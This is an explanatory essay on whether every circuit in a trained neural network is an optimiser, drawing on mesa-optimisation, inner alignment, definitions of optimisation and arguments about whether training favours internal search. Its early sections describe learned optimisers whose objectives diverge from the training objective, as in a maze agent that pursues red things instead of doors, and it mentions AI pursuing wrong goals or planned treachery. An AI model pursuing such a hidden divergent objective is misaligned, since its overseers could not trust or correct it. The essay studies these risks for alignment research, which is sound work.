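# Is every circuit in a neural network an optimiser or part of one?

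## Circuits, optimisers and the claim that links them

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made up of layers of simple units, called neurons, and adjustable numbers, called weights, that connect one layer to the next. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them in many small steps until the network does well on examples of some task. The resulting system works, but its engineers cannot explain how, since the weights in an image classifier, for example, don't come with labels such as "dog". Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain trained networks by taking them apart into pieces, called circuits, and working out what each piece computes.

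Every circuit in a neural network might be an optimiser or part of one. A circuit might instead apply a rule of thumb, evaluate a formula or look up a stored answer.

### What a circuit is

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph of a neural network". The subgraph's nodes are features, and its edges are the weights between them in the original network. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input, such as how strongly a patch of an image resembles a curve. It may be the output of one neuron or a weighted combination of several neurons in the same layer. Many of the circuits in the paper have fewer than a dozen features, though the definition allows much larger ones.

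Olah and colleagues take their examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One family of its neurons responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. An earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects each of them to each later detector. Where the two share an orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the later detector adds up evidence for a short stretch of curve at every point on that path. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation connect through negative weights, which reduce the later detector's response. To check this interpretation, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand to match the algorithm as they understood it, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

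Other circuits in the same network are more elaborate. One spans four layers and recognises dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and neurons at the end respond to either. Olah and colleagues called such structures "meaningful algorithms". They did not call them optimisers, and a curve detector does not look like one, since it multiplies, adds and passes on the result. The dog-head circuit is a slightly harder case, because two pathways that inhibit each other somewhat resemble competing candidates.

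The boundaries between circuits depend partly on the researcher's tools. Many newer methods decompose a network by its activations, the values that its neurons take on a given input. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects in *Interpreting LM parameters* that the resulting accounts are hard to relate to the parameters that do the computing. A claim about "every circuit" is therefore very broad, because it has to hold for every piece that some reasonable method would pick out.

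### How one optimiser can produce another

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplies much of the vocabulary for the debate about optimisers inside networks. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. Rival definitions exist, but training fits this one easily. The candidates are possible settings of the weights, the objective is a measure of the network's error, and the usual training algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

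An optimiser's products need not be optimisers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of image classifiers, which are optimised for accuracy during training but "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization". A classifier does narrow many different images down to one label, but *Searching for Search* notes that this does not seem to be what people have in mind when they worry about optimisers inside networks.

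Some products of training might still be optimisers. If a task calls for planning, training could produce weights that implement a planning algorithm, which predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. The training process and the trained network would then both be optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the first the base optimiser and the second a mesa-optimiser, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". The two can have different objectives. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and that every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to plan routes to doors or to red things, and the difference won't show in its behaviour until it encounters a blue door.

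### Four ways to pay six

A small puzzle makes the alternatives concrete. The task is to pay a given total with the fewest coins, when coins come only in values 1, 3 and 4. Four kinds of circuit could do the job, and they handle a total of 6 like this:

| Kind of circuit | How it works | How it pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Produces candidates, scores them on an objective and uses the scores to choose | Compares 4+1+1, 3+3, 3+1+1+1 and six 1s; returns 3+3 |
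| Heuristic | Applies a simple rule that usually gives a good answer | Takes the largest coin that fits, again and again; returns 4+1+1 |
| Direct computation | Follows a fixed procedure that gives the exact answer | Divides by 4 and adjusts for the remainder; returns 3+3 |
| Memory | Returns the answer stored under a matching key | Finds the entry for 6; returns 3+3 |

The greedy rule of taking the largest coin fails only at 6, 10, 14 and every fourth total after that. The direct computation corrects those cases. It divides the total by 4, uses that many 4s, and adds one coin of the remainder's value if the remainder is 1 or 3. If the remainder is 2, it replaces one of the 4s with two 3s, except when the total is 2, where there is no 4 to replace and it uses two 1s. This gives the right answer for every total without comparing different ways of paying.

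For totals from 1 to 5, all four circuits return the same coins, so watching only those totals would not reveal which circuit was at work. More generally, Evan Hubinger said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that a model with an internal objective and a model with a collection of heuristics can produce the same results throughout training and then behave very differently on new inputs. This is one reason he and his co-authors defined an optimiser by its internal structure, and why researchers have to intervene on a network's internals as well as watch its answers to classify a circuit.

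### Three claims of different strength

Three claims are easy to confuse. The existence claim is that some trained networks contain an optimiser. The whole-network claim is that a particular network, taken as one algorithm, is an optimiser. The universal claim is that every circuit in a network is an optimiser or part of one.

The claim that some neural networks contain optimisers has decent support. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analysed a small network of 1.28 million parameters that had learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found components that represent plans, others that extend the plans and a mechanism that selects among them, and they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* goes further and argues that mesa-optimisation is the natural answer to any "sufficiently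 difficult" training objective. That prediction is about whole systems that face hard tasks, and it doesn't imply that each of their circuits is an optimiser or part of one.

The word "mesa-optimiser" was coined for the whole-network claim, though readers have often missed this. Hubinger and colleagues warned that it does not mean "subsystem" or "subagent": a mesa-optimiser is a neural network that implements some optimisation process, not an agent that emerges somewhere inside the network. Hubinger later explained in an online exchange that the alternative term "inner optimizer" had fairly consistently led readers to picture several emergent subsystems, each acting as an optimiser, when he and his colleagues meant the whole learned algorithm as a single optimiser. The misunderstanding they were trying to prevent is quite close to the universal claim.

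The claim that every circuit is an optimiser or part of one does not follow from either of the other claims, except in a trivial sense. If a whole network is an optimiser, then every circuit in it is part of one. For the claim to be informative, "part" has to mean that the circuit contributes to the search, such as by proposing or scoring candidates. The curve detector is then a counterexample, because it sits in an image classifier, the type of network that Hubinger and colleagues gave as an example of a non-optimiser. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every circuit, so defending the claim requires a looser definition of an optimiser.

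Nobody appears to have defended the universal claim in print, at least not for the circuits that researchers find in trained networks. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest. It describes a model and its training process as a set of nested optimisation problems, in which all elements are "optimizing their own internal objective". This description depends heavily on including the training. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. In the paper's scheme, attention adapts constantly to the input, while the MLP layers have an update frequency of zero. The optimisation that shaped the MLP weights ended with pre-training, so the scheme gives no reason to think that a circuit in those layers is still optimising anything.

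In *YuriiFormer*, Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) also come close to claiming that every circuit is an optimiser or part of one. They interpret every attention and MLP layer as a step of an optimisation algorithm, but decline to say that the layers consistently minimise or maximise one fixed quantity. Their interpretation depends on the form of the layers and not on what the network has learned, so it cannot be used to distinguish a circuit that plans from one that detects curves.

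The claim also has weaker and more conditional versions. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that a system might acquire several agent modules, each of which might optimise, if its training both encouraged subagent-like preferences and selected strongly for optimisers. In an online discussion of human values, one contributor proposed that most circuits in the brain are mesa-optimisers whose objectives include being retained by the brain, then contrasted the brain with current deep learning models. By contrast, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* holds that gradient descent tends to produce shallow, task-specific circuits.

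### What hangs on the answer

Whether a circuit is an optimiser matters regardless of the universal claim, because at least one plan for making AI systems safe works only on optimisers. John Wentworth (2022) called this plan "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It assumes that an AI system ends up with an internal concept of something its designers would like it to aim for, such as what the user intends, and that the system develops a general-purpose search process whose target can change. If both assumptions hold, engineers with very good interpretability tools could find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to target the concept.

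This would let engineers set the objective themselves, removing the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained optimiser pursues a different objective from the one used in training. Wentworth acknowledged that somebody would still have to choose a good objective, and he did not consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The coin example shows why the plan needs a search process. Suppose the goal changes from the fewest coins to the most. Engineers only have to reverse the optimiser's scoring, and the same circuit then pays 6 with six 1s. The greedy rule has no score to reverse, the division procedure is useless for the new goal, and the stored table needs a new entry for every total above 2. Even if the universal claim were true, it would not help the plan much, because engineers would have a great many targets to change in a network where each circuit had its own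 objective.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disputed the search assumption in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He thought it "will probably be false in the systems we care about", partly because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works and the arguments for it seemed weak to him. He also argued that a model limited to 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations cannot consider 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might consider ten, or a million, but then most of the work lies in generating good plans, and changing the target used to choose among them may not fix how they are generated.

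Wentworth answered that search need not be brute force, because search algorithms can generate their own shortcuts by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He clarified that he meant a search routine that other parts of the system call, and that calls itself to solve subproblems. Only the outermost call would need a new target. Shah accepted this as a plausible design for a learned program, but still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they had trained on, with search in a "more cursory role".

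Another commenter pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If Stockfish were instead given a goal about the number of its pawns, the search would still run, but the shortcuts and the table of solved endgames would no longer help. It would compete poorly with a program built for the new goal. How much this matters depends on how fierce the competition is, and one participant thought that a system that pursued human values inefficiently might still pursue them well enough.

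*Clarifying mesa optimization* doubts that engineers would find a separate search process. A chess grandmaster with one second to move is probably relying on heuristics shaped by years of slower, more explicit search, rather than running a sophisticated tree search. The essay expects current networks to work in a similar way, through a "complicated stack of heuristics" that borrows elements from several optimisation procedures. It makes the testable prediction that a language model will use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, even though one search algorithm could in theory handle both. If so, engineers would have no single target to change. Wentworth suggested that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous, but that depends on whether dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which he left open.

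## What makes a component an optimiser, or part of one

Wentworth's plan requires engineers to find a search process inside an AI system, but researchers disagree about what the engineers should look for. Some researchers define an optimiser by the steps it carries out, and others define it by its results. Whether a thermostat counts as an optimiser depends on the definition. The definition matters even more for the parts of a network, which seldom look like a complete search.

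### Definitions by structure and by result

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its structure, requiring an internal search guided by a represented objective. A further reason not to rely on behaviour is that every system maximises some objective. A brick perfectly maximises one that awards 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else, but knowing this doesn't help predict what the brick will do. Hubinger and colleagues were less sure that search was the right structure to require. They expected search to produce behaviour aimed at a coherent goal, but conceded in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

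The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way to score results, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by the supposed optimiser's preferences, then count how many are at least as good as the one that occurred. If all outcomes are equally likely without an optimiser, the optimisation power in bits is:

log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

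An outcome that only one random try in a million would match or beat scores about 20 bits. In the coin puzzle there are four ways to pay 6, and 3+3 is the best of them, so a circuit that returns 3+3 scores 2 bits. The greedy rule's answer, 4+1+1, is second best and scores 1 bit. The score depends only on the answer a circuit returns, so the division procedure and the stored table, which also return 3+3, score the same 2 bits as the circuit that searches.

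Yudkowsky added the condition that an observer should call something an optimiser only if no better description makes the idea unnecessary. There is no point in attributing a preference for heads to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. He acknowledged that this condition depends on what the observer knows, because a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without referring to the person's goals. This is awkward for interpretability, because a circuit would stop qualifying as an optimiser once a researcher worked out exactly how it plans and so had a mechanical description of it.

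The entry *Optimization* on the discussion site LessWrong, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, partly avoids this problem by treating optimisation as a viewpoint that is useful when it makes outcomes easier to predict. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them at chess, though few could predict its next move. Where a ball rolling down a complicated mountain will get stuck can be predicted by following the slope step by step, but not by assuming that the ball is heading for the bottom by the fastest route. Stockfish is therefore more of an optimiser than the ball, even though a person could in principle know Stockfish's workings in greater detail.

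Alex Flint counts a ball rolling in a valley as an optimising system, though a weak one. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. If somebody overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down towards 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after that kind of change. Overwriting x with −1 would take this program outside the basin, and it would move to −1.414 instead.

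Billiard balls in motion fail Flint's test because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails because a nudge puts it into a new orbit, where it stays.

A system can meet Flint's definition without meeting the internal-search definition, and vice versa. The ball returns to the bottom of its valley without comparing any candidates. The coin optimiser compares candidates, but it may not recover from a disturbance. Suppose it has already tried 3+3, and somebody replaces its record of the best option so far with 3+1+1+1. The only candidate left is six 1s, which is worse, so the circuit returns 3+1+1+1 instead of 3+3.

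A reviewer writing beneath Flint's essay objected that his definition is the standard notion of an attractor from dynamical systems theory, and that it leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards its goal in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that a definition that doesn't require this ability also counts pandemics and runaway global warming as optimisers, though they call for very different solutions from dangerous AI.

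### Selection and control

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimiser" for two things. A selection process can try a candidate, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final output matters. A control process gets a single attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, so it has to use its sensor readings to correct its course as it flies.

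The internal-search definition covers selection but not control. Demski thought this choice "isn't obviously right". He described plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without containing an identifiable target. A powerful AI system of that sort might pursue the wrong thing quite effectively without searching, though he thought it would not do so through explicitly planned treachery.

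Selection and control processes often contain each other. A chess program is a controller, because it can't take its moves back, but it chooses each move by selection. A good selection process needs something like a controller to decide which candidate to try next, since every evaluation takes computing time. So a circuit that is part of a search might itself be a controller, like a thermostat.

Demski could not find a sharp line between selection and control. He considered defining selection as optimisation in which only the end result matters, but evolution is clearly selection and doesn't fit that definition, because it runs on living organisms the whole time. He also considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing the same system. For example, someone asking how a chess program will do against an opponent treats it as a controller, while someone studying how it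 explores possible moves treats it as a selection process.

### Whether solving equations counts as search

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov adopted Demski's notion of selection. He defined search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, with a process being more search-like the more candidates it considers. Wentworth replied in the comments that this described only brute-force search. He defined a general search process much more broadly, as one that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. He gave gradient descent as an example. It works for a very wide range of objectives, and almost none of its work is evaluating the consequences of separate options, because the slope of the objective already shows which way to go.

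Vendrov agreed that gradient descent was a central example of search, but his reason was that it typically evaluates its objective on millions of candidates. His counterexample was Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method for solving linear equations. It adds and subtracts multiples of the equations until each contains a single unknown. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, subtracting the first equation from the second leaves −2y = −4, so y is 2 and x is 3. The method never tests candidate values of x and y. Vendrov thought it "quite strange" to call this a search algorithm, even though it meets Wentworth's definition by taking in a problem and returning the solution.

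Another commenter thought the definition also covered lookup tables and "literally every way to solve problems". Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. He added that AI researchers have historically used "search" in this general sense, and that the arguments about mesa-optimisers depend on that sense.

Wentworth's definition excludes the lookup table, since a stored list of coin payments is useless for anything else. It doesn't settle whether Gauss-Jordan elimination counts, because that method solves infinitely many problems, all of one type, and Wentworth gave no rule for how broad the class of problems has to be. His definition also treats a circuit that compares every way of paying a sum, but can only look for the fewest coins, as a special-purpose method, whereas Vendrov's counts it as a search. Vendrov eventually replaced the word "search"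 with "selection".

The disagreement affects what researchers should look for in a network. Wentworth pointed out that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and little on considering particular solutions directly. Vendrov called such reasoning "not very search-like", because it might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. *Searching for Search* gives an example from chess, where a player may look for threats before looking for moves, because every successful plan has to deal with them. The candidates are then threats. A researcher who looked for representations of possible moves in the player's brain, or in a network that worked the same way, could conclude that no search was going on.

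### Bottle caps, thermostats and image classifiers

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, used the bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions based on results. A cap makes water far more likely to stay in the bottle, so a naive measure of results would classify the cap as an optimiser. Yudkowsky's extra condition rules it out, because describing the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape predicts everything it does. Flint rules it out because the target states, with all the water inside, are the same as the starting states, and a drop that gets outside has no tendency to go back in.

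The definitions split more evenly on thermostats. A real thermostat explicitly represents its target temperature, so it meets the internal-search definition's requirement for an objective, but it doesn't search. It compares the room's temperature with the target and applies a fixed rule. Even if heating on and heating off count as candidates, it never scores them. The thermostat is a clear, simple case of control, and together with the room it meets Flint's definition, because the temperature returns to the target after somebody opens a window.

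The image classifier is the hardest case. Flint gives a network that identifies faces as an example of an AI system that is not an optimising system. *Searching for Search* points out that his definition nevertheless seems to fit the computation inside such a network, because the layers narrow many images down to one label. Testing the network by disturbing it does not clearly exclude it either. Replacing a layer's activations with those from another photograph would change the label, but Flint allows a system to have several targets and to switch between them when disturbed.

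A classifier could also be mistaken for an internal search. It typically scores every possible label and returns the highest-scoring one, which resembles evaluating candidates. *Clarifying mesa optimization* raises the same worry about attention layers, which scan many inputs and reweigh them. It says that these layers might technically meet the definition, but that viewing them as optimisers is an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

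Vendrov treats search as a matter of degree, and would not call an algorithm very search-like if its search contributed only a tiny fraction of the total optimisation. When a network classifies an image, picking the largest of a thousand label scores is trivial. The hard part is computing the scores from the pixels, which the network does without comparing labels.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes direct optimisers, which work out an answer to each new problem as it arises, from amortised optimisers, which have learned a function that maps a problem straight to its solution. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. Millidge puts essentially all supervised learning, including image classification, on the amortised side. An amortised optimiser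 need not search when it runs, and many of the circuits that other researchers would call heuristics fit his description.

The table shows how each definition classifies the three cases. Some of these classifications are inferences, because most of the writers did not discuss all three.

| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search, or selection | No | No | No, unless picking the top label counts |
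| Optimisation power, if no simpler description will do | No | No | Arguably, as its label is easier to predict than its workings |
| Convergence on a small target set | No | Yes, together with the room | Disputed |
| Control | No | Yes | Unclear, as it gets no feedback on its answer |
| General problem solving | No | No | No |

### What it takes to be a part

Being part of an optimiser has to mean more than feeding into one. Otherwise, if picking the top label made the last step of a classifier an optimiser, every circuit before that step would count as part of an optimiser, and the claim that every circuit is an optimiser or part of one would be trivially true of the classifier. A single planner near the output of a language model would have the same effect. Counting every circuit as a part because the whole network is an optimiser makes the claim trivial in the same way.

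Filan's other example, the liver, shows how hard it is to say what makes something an optimiser. A person whose liver fails can't work, so a working liver leads to a much higher bank balance than a missing one. Yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimising the bank balance. The liver is a harder case than the bottle cap because no short mechanical description predicts everything it does.

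Flint answered that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that the liver is necessary to it, but that the question of whether the liver is the part "doing" the optimisation has no answer in general. Similarly, a car can't move without its fuel pump, but it would be odd to ask whether the pump is the true source of the motion. Some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, do divide fairly well into an optimiser and the thing it optimises. A tree grows towards its full size even after somebody cuts off a branch, but it doesn't divide this way, because its DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cells, and the cells depend on the rest of the tree for energy and water.

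If Flint is right, the universal claim is hard to defend. For many circuits, there would be no answer to whether they are optimisers, and calling them parts of one would mean only that some larger system needs them. But he may be too pessimistic about parts. A mechanic can say that the fuel pump helps to move the car and that the radio doesn't, without deciding which component is the true source of motion.

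The coin puzzle has a component like the fuel pump. To find the payment with the fewest coins, the search needs an adder that counts the coins in each candidate. Given 4+1+1, the adder returns 3. It would do the same if the goal were to use the most coins, so it optimises nothing itself, but the search can't score candidates without it. The search also needs a circuit that reads the total to be paid. Intuitively, the adder is part of the search and this circuit only supplies the search's input, and a good criterion should separate the two.

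One candidate criterion is exclusive use, which counts a component as part of an optimiser if it serves only the search. The problem is that the answer then depends on what else the network does. If the network also used the adder to count apples, the adder would no longer qualify, even though its role in paying would be unchanged. In a network that only paid sums of money, the reader would qualify too.

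Selective damage is easier to test. A component counts as a part if removing it harms the search more than it harms the network's other abilities, which researchers can measure by ablation. This criterion sensibly excludes the liver, since losing it ruins everything a person does, not just their earning power. But it requires other abilities to compare against, and a network trained on a single puzzle may have hardly any. The result also depends on which abilities researchers test. For example, removing the reader could ruin the payments but leave the network's spelling intact, which would make the reader look like part of the search.

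The most informative criterion is whether the component performs an identifiable step of the search, such as proposing candidates, scoring them, comparing the scores or making the choice. The adder qualifies because it helps to score candidates. The reader does not, because it finishes its work before there are any candidates. Both classifications stay the same if the network later uses the component for other things too. However, this criterion requires much more evidence, because researchers have to find the candidates inside the network and then show that the component acts on them.

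Even under this strict criterion, a part of an optimiser can be a heuristic. Millidge describes game-playing systems that combine a search with amortised functions, which map a position straight to an answer without comparing alternatives. One function suggests good moves for the search to start from. Another estimates how promising a position is, so the search doesn't have to play it out. Both functions are heuristics, and both are parts of the search. Evidence that a circuit is a heuristic is therefore not automatically evidence against its being part of an optimiser, or vice versa.

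### When the search has no fixed place

A step of a search is easier to identify if the whole search is in one place, but *Clarifying mesa optimization* argues that it probably won't be in current networks. Information passes through each layer of a transformer only once per forward pass, so a repeated step needs a separate copy in every layer where it runs. If a network could do only one step of tree search per layer, it would probably do better by using those layers for heuristics instead.

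Networks can also pack many features into overlapping sets of neurons, which lets a layer work on several tasks at once. One layer might simulate the effects of a few actions and a later layer might judge the results, while both contribute to other computations. The essay therefore predicts that optimisation will increase gradually as models improve, with no clear point at which a network becomes an optimiser.

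As a test, the authors predicted that a network trained on small knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, would not rediscover the standard algorithms for solving them. A commenter disagreed, at least for networks with more layers than the largest weight limit. The commenter expected such a network to learn dynamic programming, which works out the best value for each weight limit in turn, because it would have room to do so. The commenter also thought that a network able to do so much at once would have room for a copy of a general search routine in every layer, if that routine helped with enough different tasks. One of the authors replied that finding dynamic programming in a trained network would change their view of mesa-optimisation "quite a bit".

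*Searching for Search* gives a reason to think there may be some separation between the components that set a target and those that pursue it. A search that can handle many different problems has to receive its target as an input, because a target built into every step would be hard to change. Even a system with only one overall goal needs this flexibility if it breaks its problem into subproblems, each with its own target. The argument is strongest for general-purpose search and weaker for a network that plays one game and never needs to break it into subproblems.

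If a search is spread through a network, few components would serve the search alone, and removing any one of them would probably harm several abilities at once. Looking for components that only the search uses, or whose removal harms only the search, would therefore be a poor way to find its parts. Researchers could still look for steps of the search, even if each step were spread across several layers.

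One researcher proposed looking for individual steps of search, such as scoring options or eliminating them, after trying to define search and finding that the methods people call search have very little in common. Some generate random options and keep the best. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single option, while binary search starts with the whole range and discards half of it at a time. A definition broad enough for all of these amounts to little more than repeatedly revising sets of options until one action remains, which gives an experimenter nothing specific to look for. The individual steps are easier to define. Finding one would give researchers a place to start looking for the others, and watching the steps appear during training might warn them that a model was close to being able to search.

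The proposal's list of steps must be more precise before it can help classify circuits. Besides scoring and eliminating options, it includes "thinking", which means keeping the same options while changing how the system considers its input. Almost any layer arguably does this. Unless a step must act on options that the network represents, "performs a step of search" applies to nearly as many circuits as "feeds a search". Some steps are also interchangeable. Merging two options has the same effect as modifying one and eliminating the other, so two researchers could correctly describe the same circuit in different ways.

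The proposal was mostly written in 2022, and its author had become less hopeful by the time it appeared in 2024. Looking for substeps now seemed only a way to make search easier to find, and the whole effort might not be worth pursuing. Part of the worry was that many processes broad enough to count as search have no consistent objective. Researchers could then identify every step of a network's search and still find no goal to read or change.

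## Whether training favours search or cheaper methods

A network will contain a search procedure only if engineers build one in or training produces one. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training often should produce one, because search is a compact way to generate complicated behaviour. Vendrov replied that training does not select for compact programs, and that a network could make better use of the computation search requires.

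### The compression argument

Some tasks require a very complex policy, meaning a rule that determines what a system does in every situation, but training generally favours simple policies. According to Hubinger and colleagues, search resolves this tension because a short search procedure can describe a very long policy. The network can work out answers as situations arise instead of storing them all in its weights. If a task is complex enough, training should therefore tend to produce a search.

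If a maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn takes more space than a general method for finding paths. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes after seeing only one. Search saves no space in tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules give perfect play, or in labelling random noise, which has no structure to compress.

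If the coin puzzle had 100 different coin sets and totals from 1 to 100, a stored table would need 10,000 entries. The division procedure works only for coins of 1, 3 and 4, so other sets would need their own formulas. Dynamic programming works for any set and takes only a few lines of code. It finds the best payment for 1, then for 2, and so on. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, a payment of 6 must consist of one coin plus a payment of 5, 3 or 2. The best payments for those totals use two, one and two coins respectively, so dynamic programming pays 6 with two 3s.

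Hubinger and colleagues also expected search to become more useful as situations become more varied. In their toy model there are N environments, each requiring a completely different policy, and training can apply P bits of optimisation in total. It costs f(x) of those bits to produce a network that can do x bits of optimisation itself when it runs. The rest goes into tuning the network, and the environments have to share it. Each environment then receives this much optimisation:

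(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose each bit of search takes 20 bits of training. With 10 environments, adding one bit of search means 2 fewer bits of tuning for each environment and a gain of only 1 bit in each, so the training is better spent on tuning. With 100 environments, each loses only 0.2 bits of tuning and still gains 1 bit from search. The loss and gain are equal at 20 environments. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the environments have nothing in common, because tuning a heuristic that worked in many of them would help in all of them at once.

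The same paper gives reasons to doubt that training favours search. Engineers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours optimising during training and producing a model with finely tuned heuristics. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may perform no better than none.

Wentworth extended the argument in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). An efficient search needs heuristics, and if every task needed its own set, most of the saving would be lost. But some methods generate heuristics for almost any problem. One is to start with an easier version of the problem, such as a maze without its walls. Someone planning a shopping trip might likewise look for a free slot in the calendar first and work out the route later. Wentworth also argued that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the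 goal. For someone short of time, looking for a free slot first is also a good way to plan a meeting or a workout.

Wentworth also argued that search is recursive. For example, finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first require finding one to Sacramento. A single procedure that accepts any destination is more compact than a separate one for each. A commenter added that systems often face problems unlike any they have seen, where stored answers don't help, and Wentworth agreed that he had left out an important point.

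None of this supports the claim that every circuit is an optimiser or part of one. If training favours compactness, it should favour one search routine shared by many parts of the network rather than a separate optimiser in every circuit.

### A fixed budget of computation

Vendrov thought the compression argument rested on confusing gradient descent with human programmers. Programmers write short programs because their own time is usually worth more than the computer's. When the amount of computation doesn't matter, the shortest exact program is usually some kind of search. An extreme case is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order.

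Gradient descent works under different constraints, because it adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size engineers have already fixed. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov imagined a computation limited to 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search has to fit within these limits, and any resources it uses to examine bad candidates are unavailable for a better policy. He thought training might well produce a "diffuse bundle of heuristics".

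The toy model of varied environments is vulnerable to this objection because it accounts for the difficulty of building a search but not for the computation needed to run one, although a footnote mentions that limited computation puts a ceiling on x. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimisers and a penalty on description length to encourage them. They and Vendrov therefore disagree largely about which pressure is stronger in practice.

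Vendrov allowed for exceptions to his argument. It doesn't apply to control processes, which can steer towards a target without comparing candidates. It is also weaker for randomised mazes, which offer few regularities for a heuristic to exploit. Search may then need little more computation than the alternatives, so a mild preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. Some selection processes do favour short descriptions. Evolution has to specify a brain through a comparatively small genome, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. Future training methods might have a similar bottleneck, for example if they had to send updates between many computers over slow connections.

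Vendrov added another exception in response to Wentworth's essay. He called general methods for producing heuristics a strong reason to expect something like A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses estimates of the remaining distance to choose which routes to extend first. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly, and still rejected the compression argument.

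Another commenter asked why a network had to contain either pure search or none, and expected training to produce many heuristics and an efficient search that relied on them. Vendrov agreed that networks might already be learning something like this. He added that a more efficient search considers fewer bad options, and that an infinitely efficient one would consider none, which would make it a form of control. The compute budget is therefore a good argument against long, poorly guided searches, but a much weaker one against a network that uses heuristics to pick three promising moves and then compares them.

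### Short programs and small weights

Both sides accept that training favours simplicity in some sense. This is a weak claim because, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out, any method of prediction favours simplicity under some measure of description length. The dispute therefore depends on which measure applies to neural networks.

Wentworth's measure was the number of weights that a policy needs. If a policy needs few weights, the others can vary freely, so many settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to reach one. Vendrov thought that training instead favours weights with a small norm, which measures their overall size. Engineers commonly use weight decay, which reduces the norm by shrinking the weights a little at every step. A commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, said he had some mathematics hinting that a small norm and a short description might be roughly equivalent.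 Vendrov replied that such an equivalence could change his mind.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has since proved a version of the equivalence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Musat considered looped networks, which apply the same layer again and again, with weights of fixed precision. For large K, the smallest sum of squared weights that can compute the function is proportional to:

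K ÷ log<sub>2</sub>K

In these networks, shrinking the weights as far as possible amounts to looking for a short program. This supports Bushnaq and the compression argument, but the proof is about the best possible setting of the weights, which gradient descent may never reach. It also doesn't cover ordinary transformers, which are not looped.

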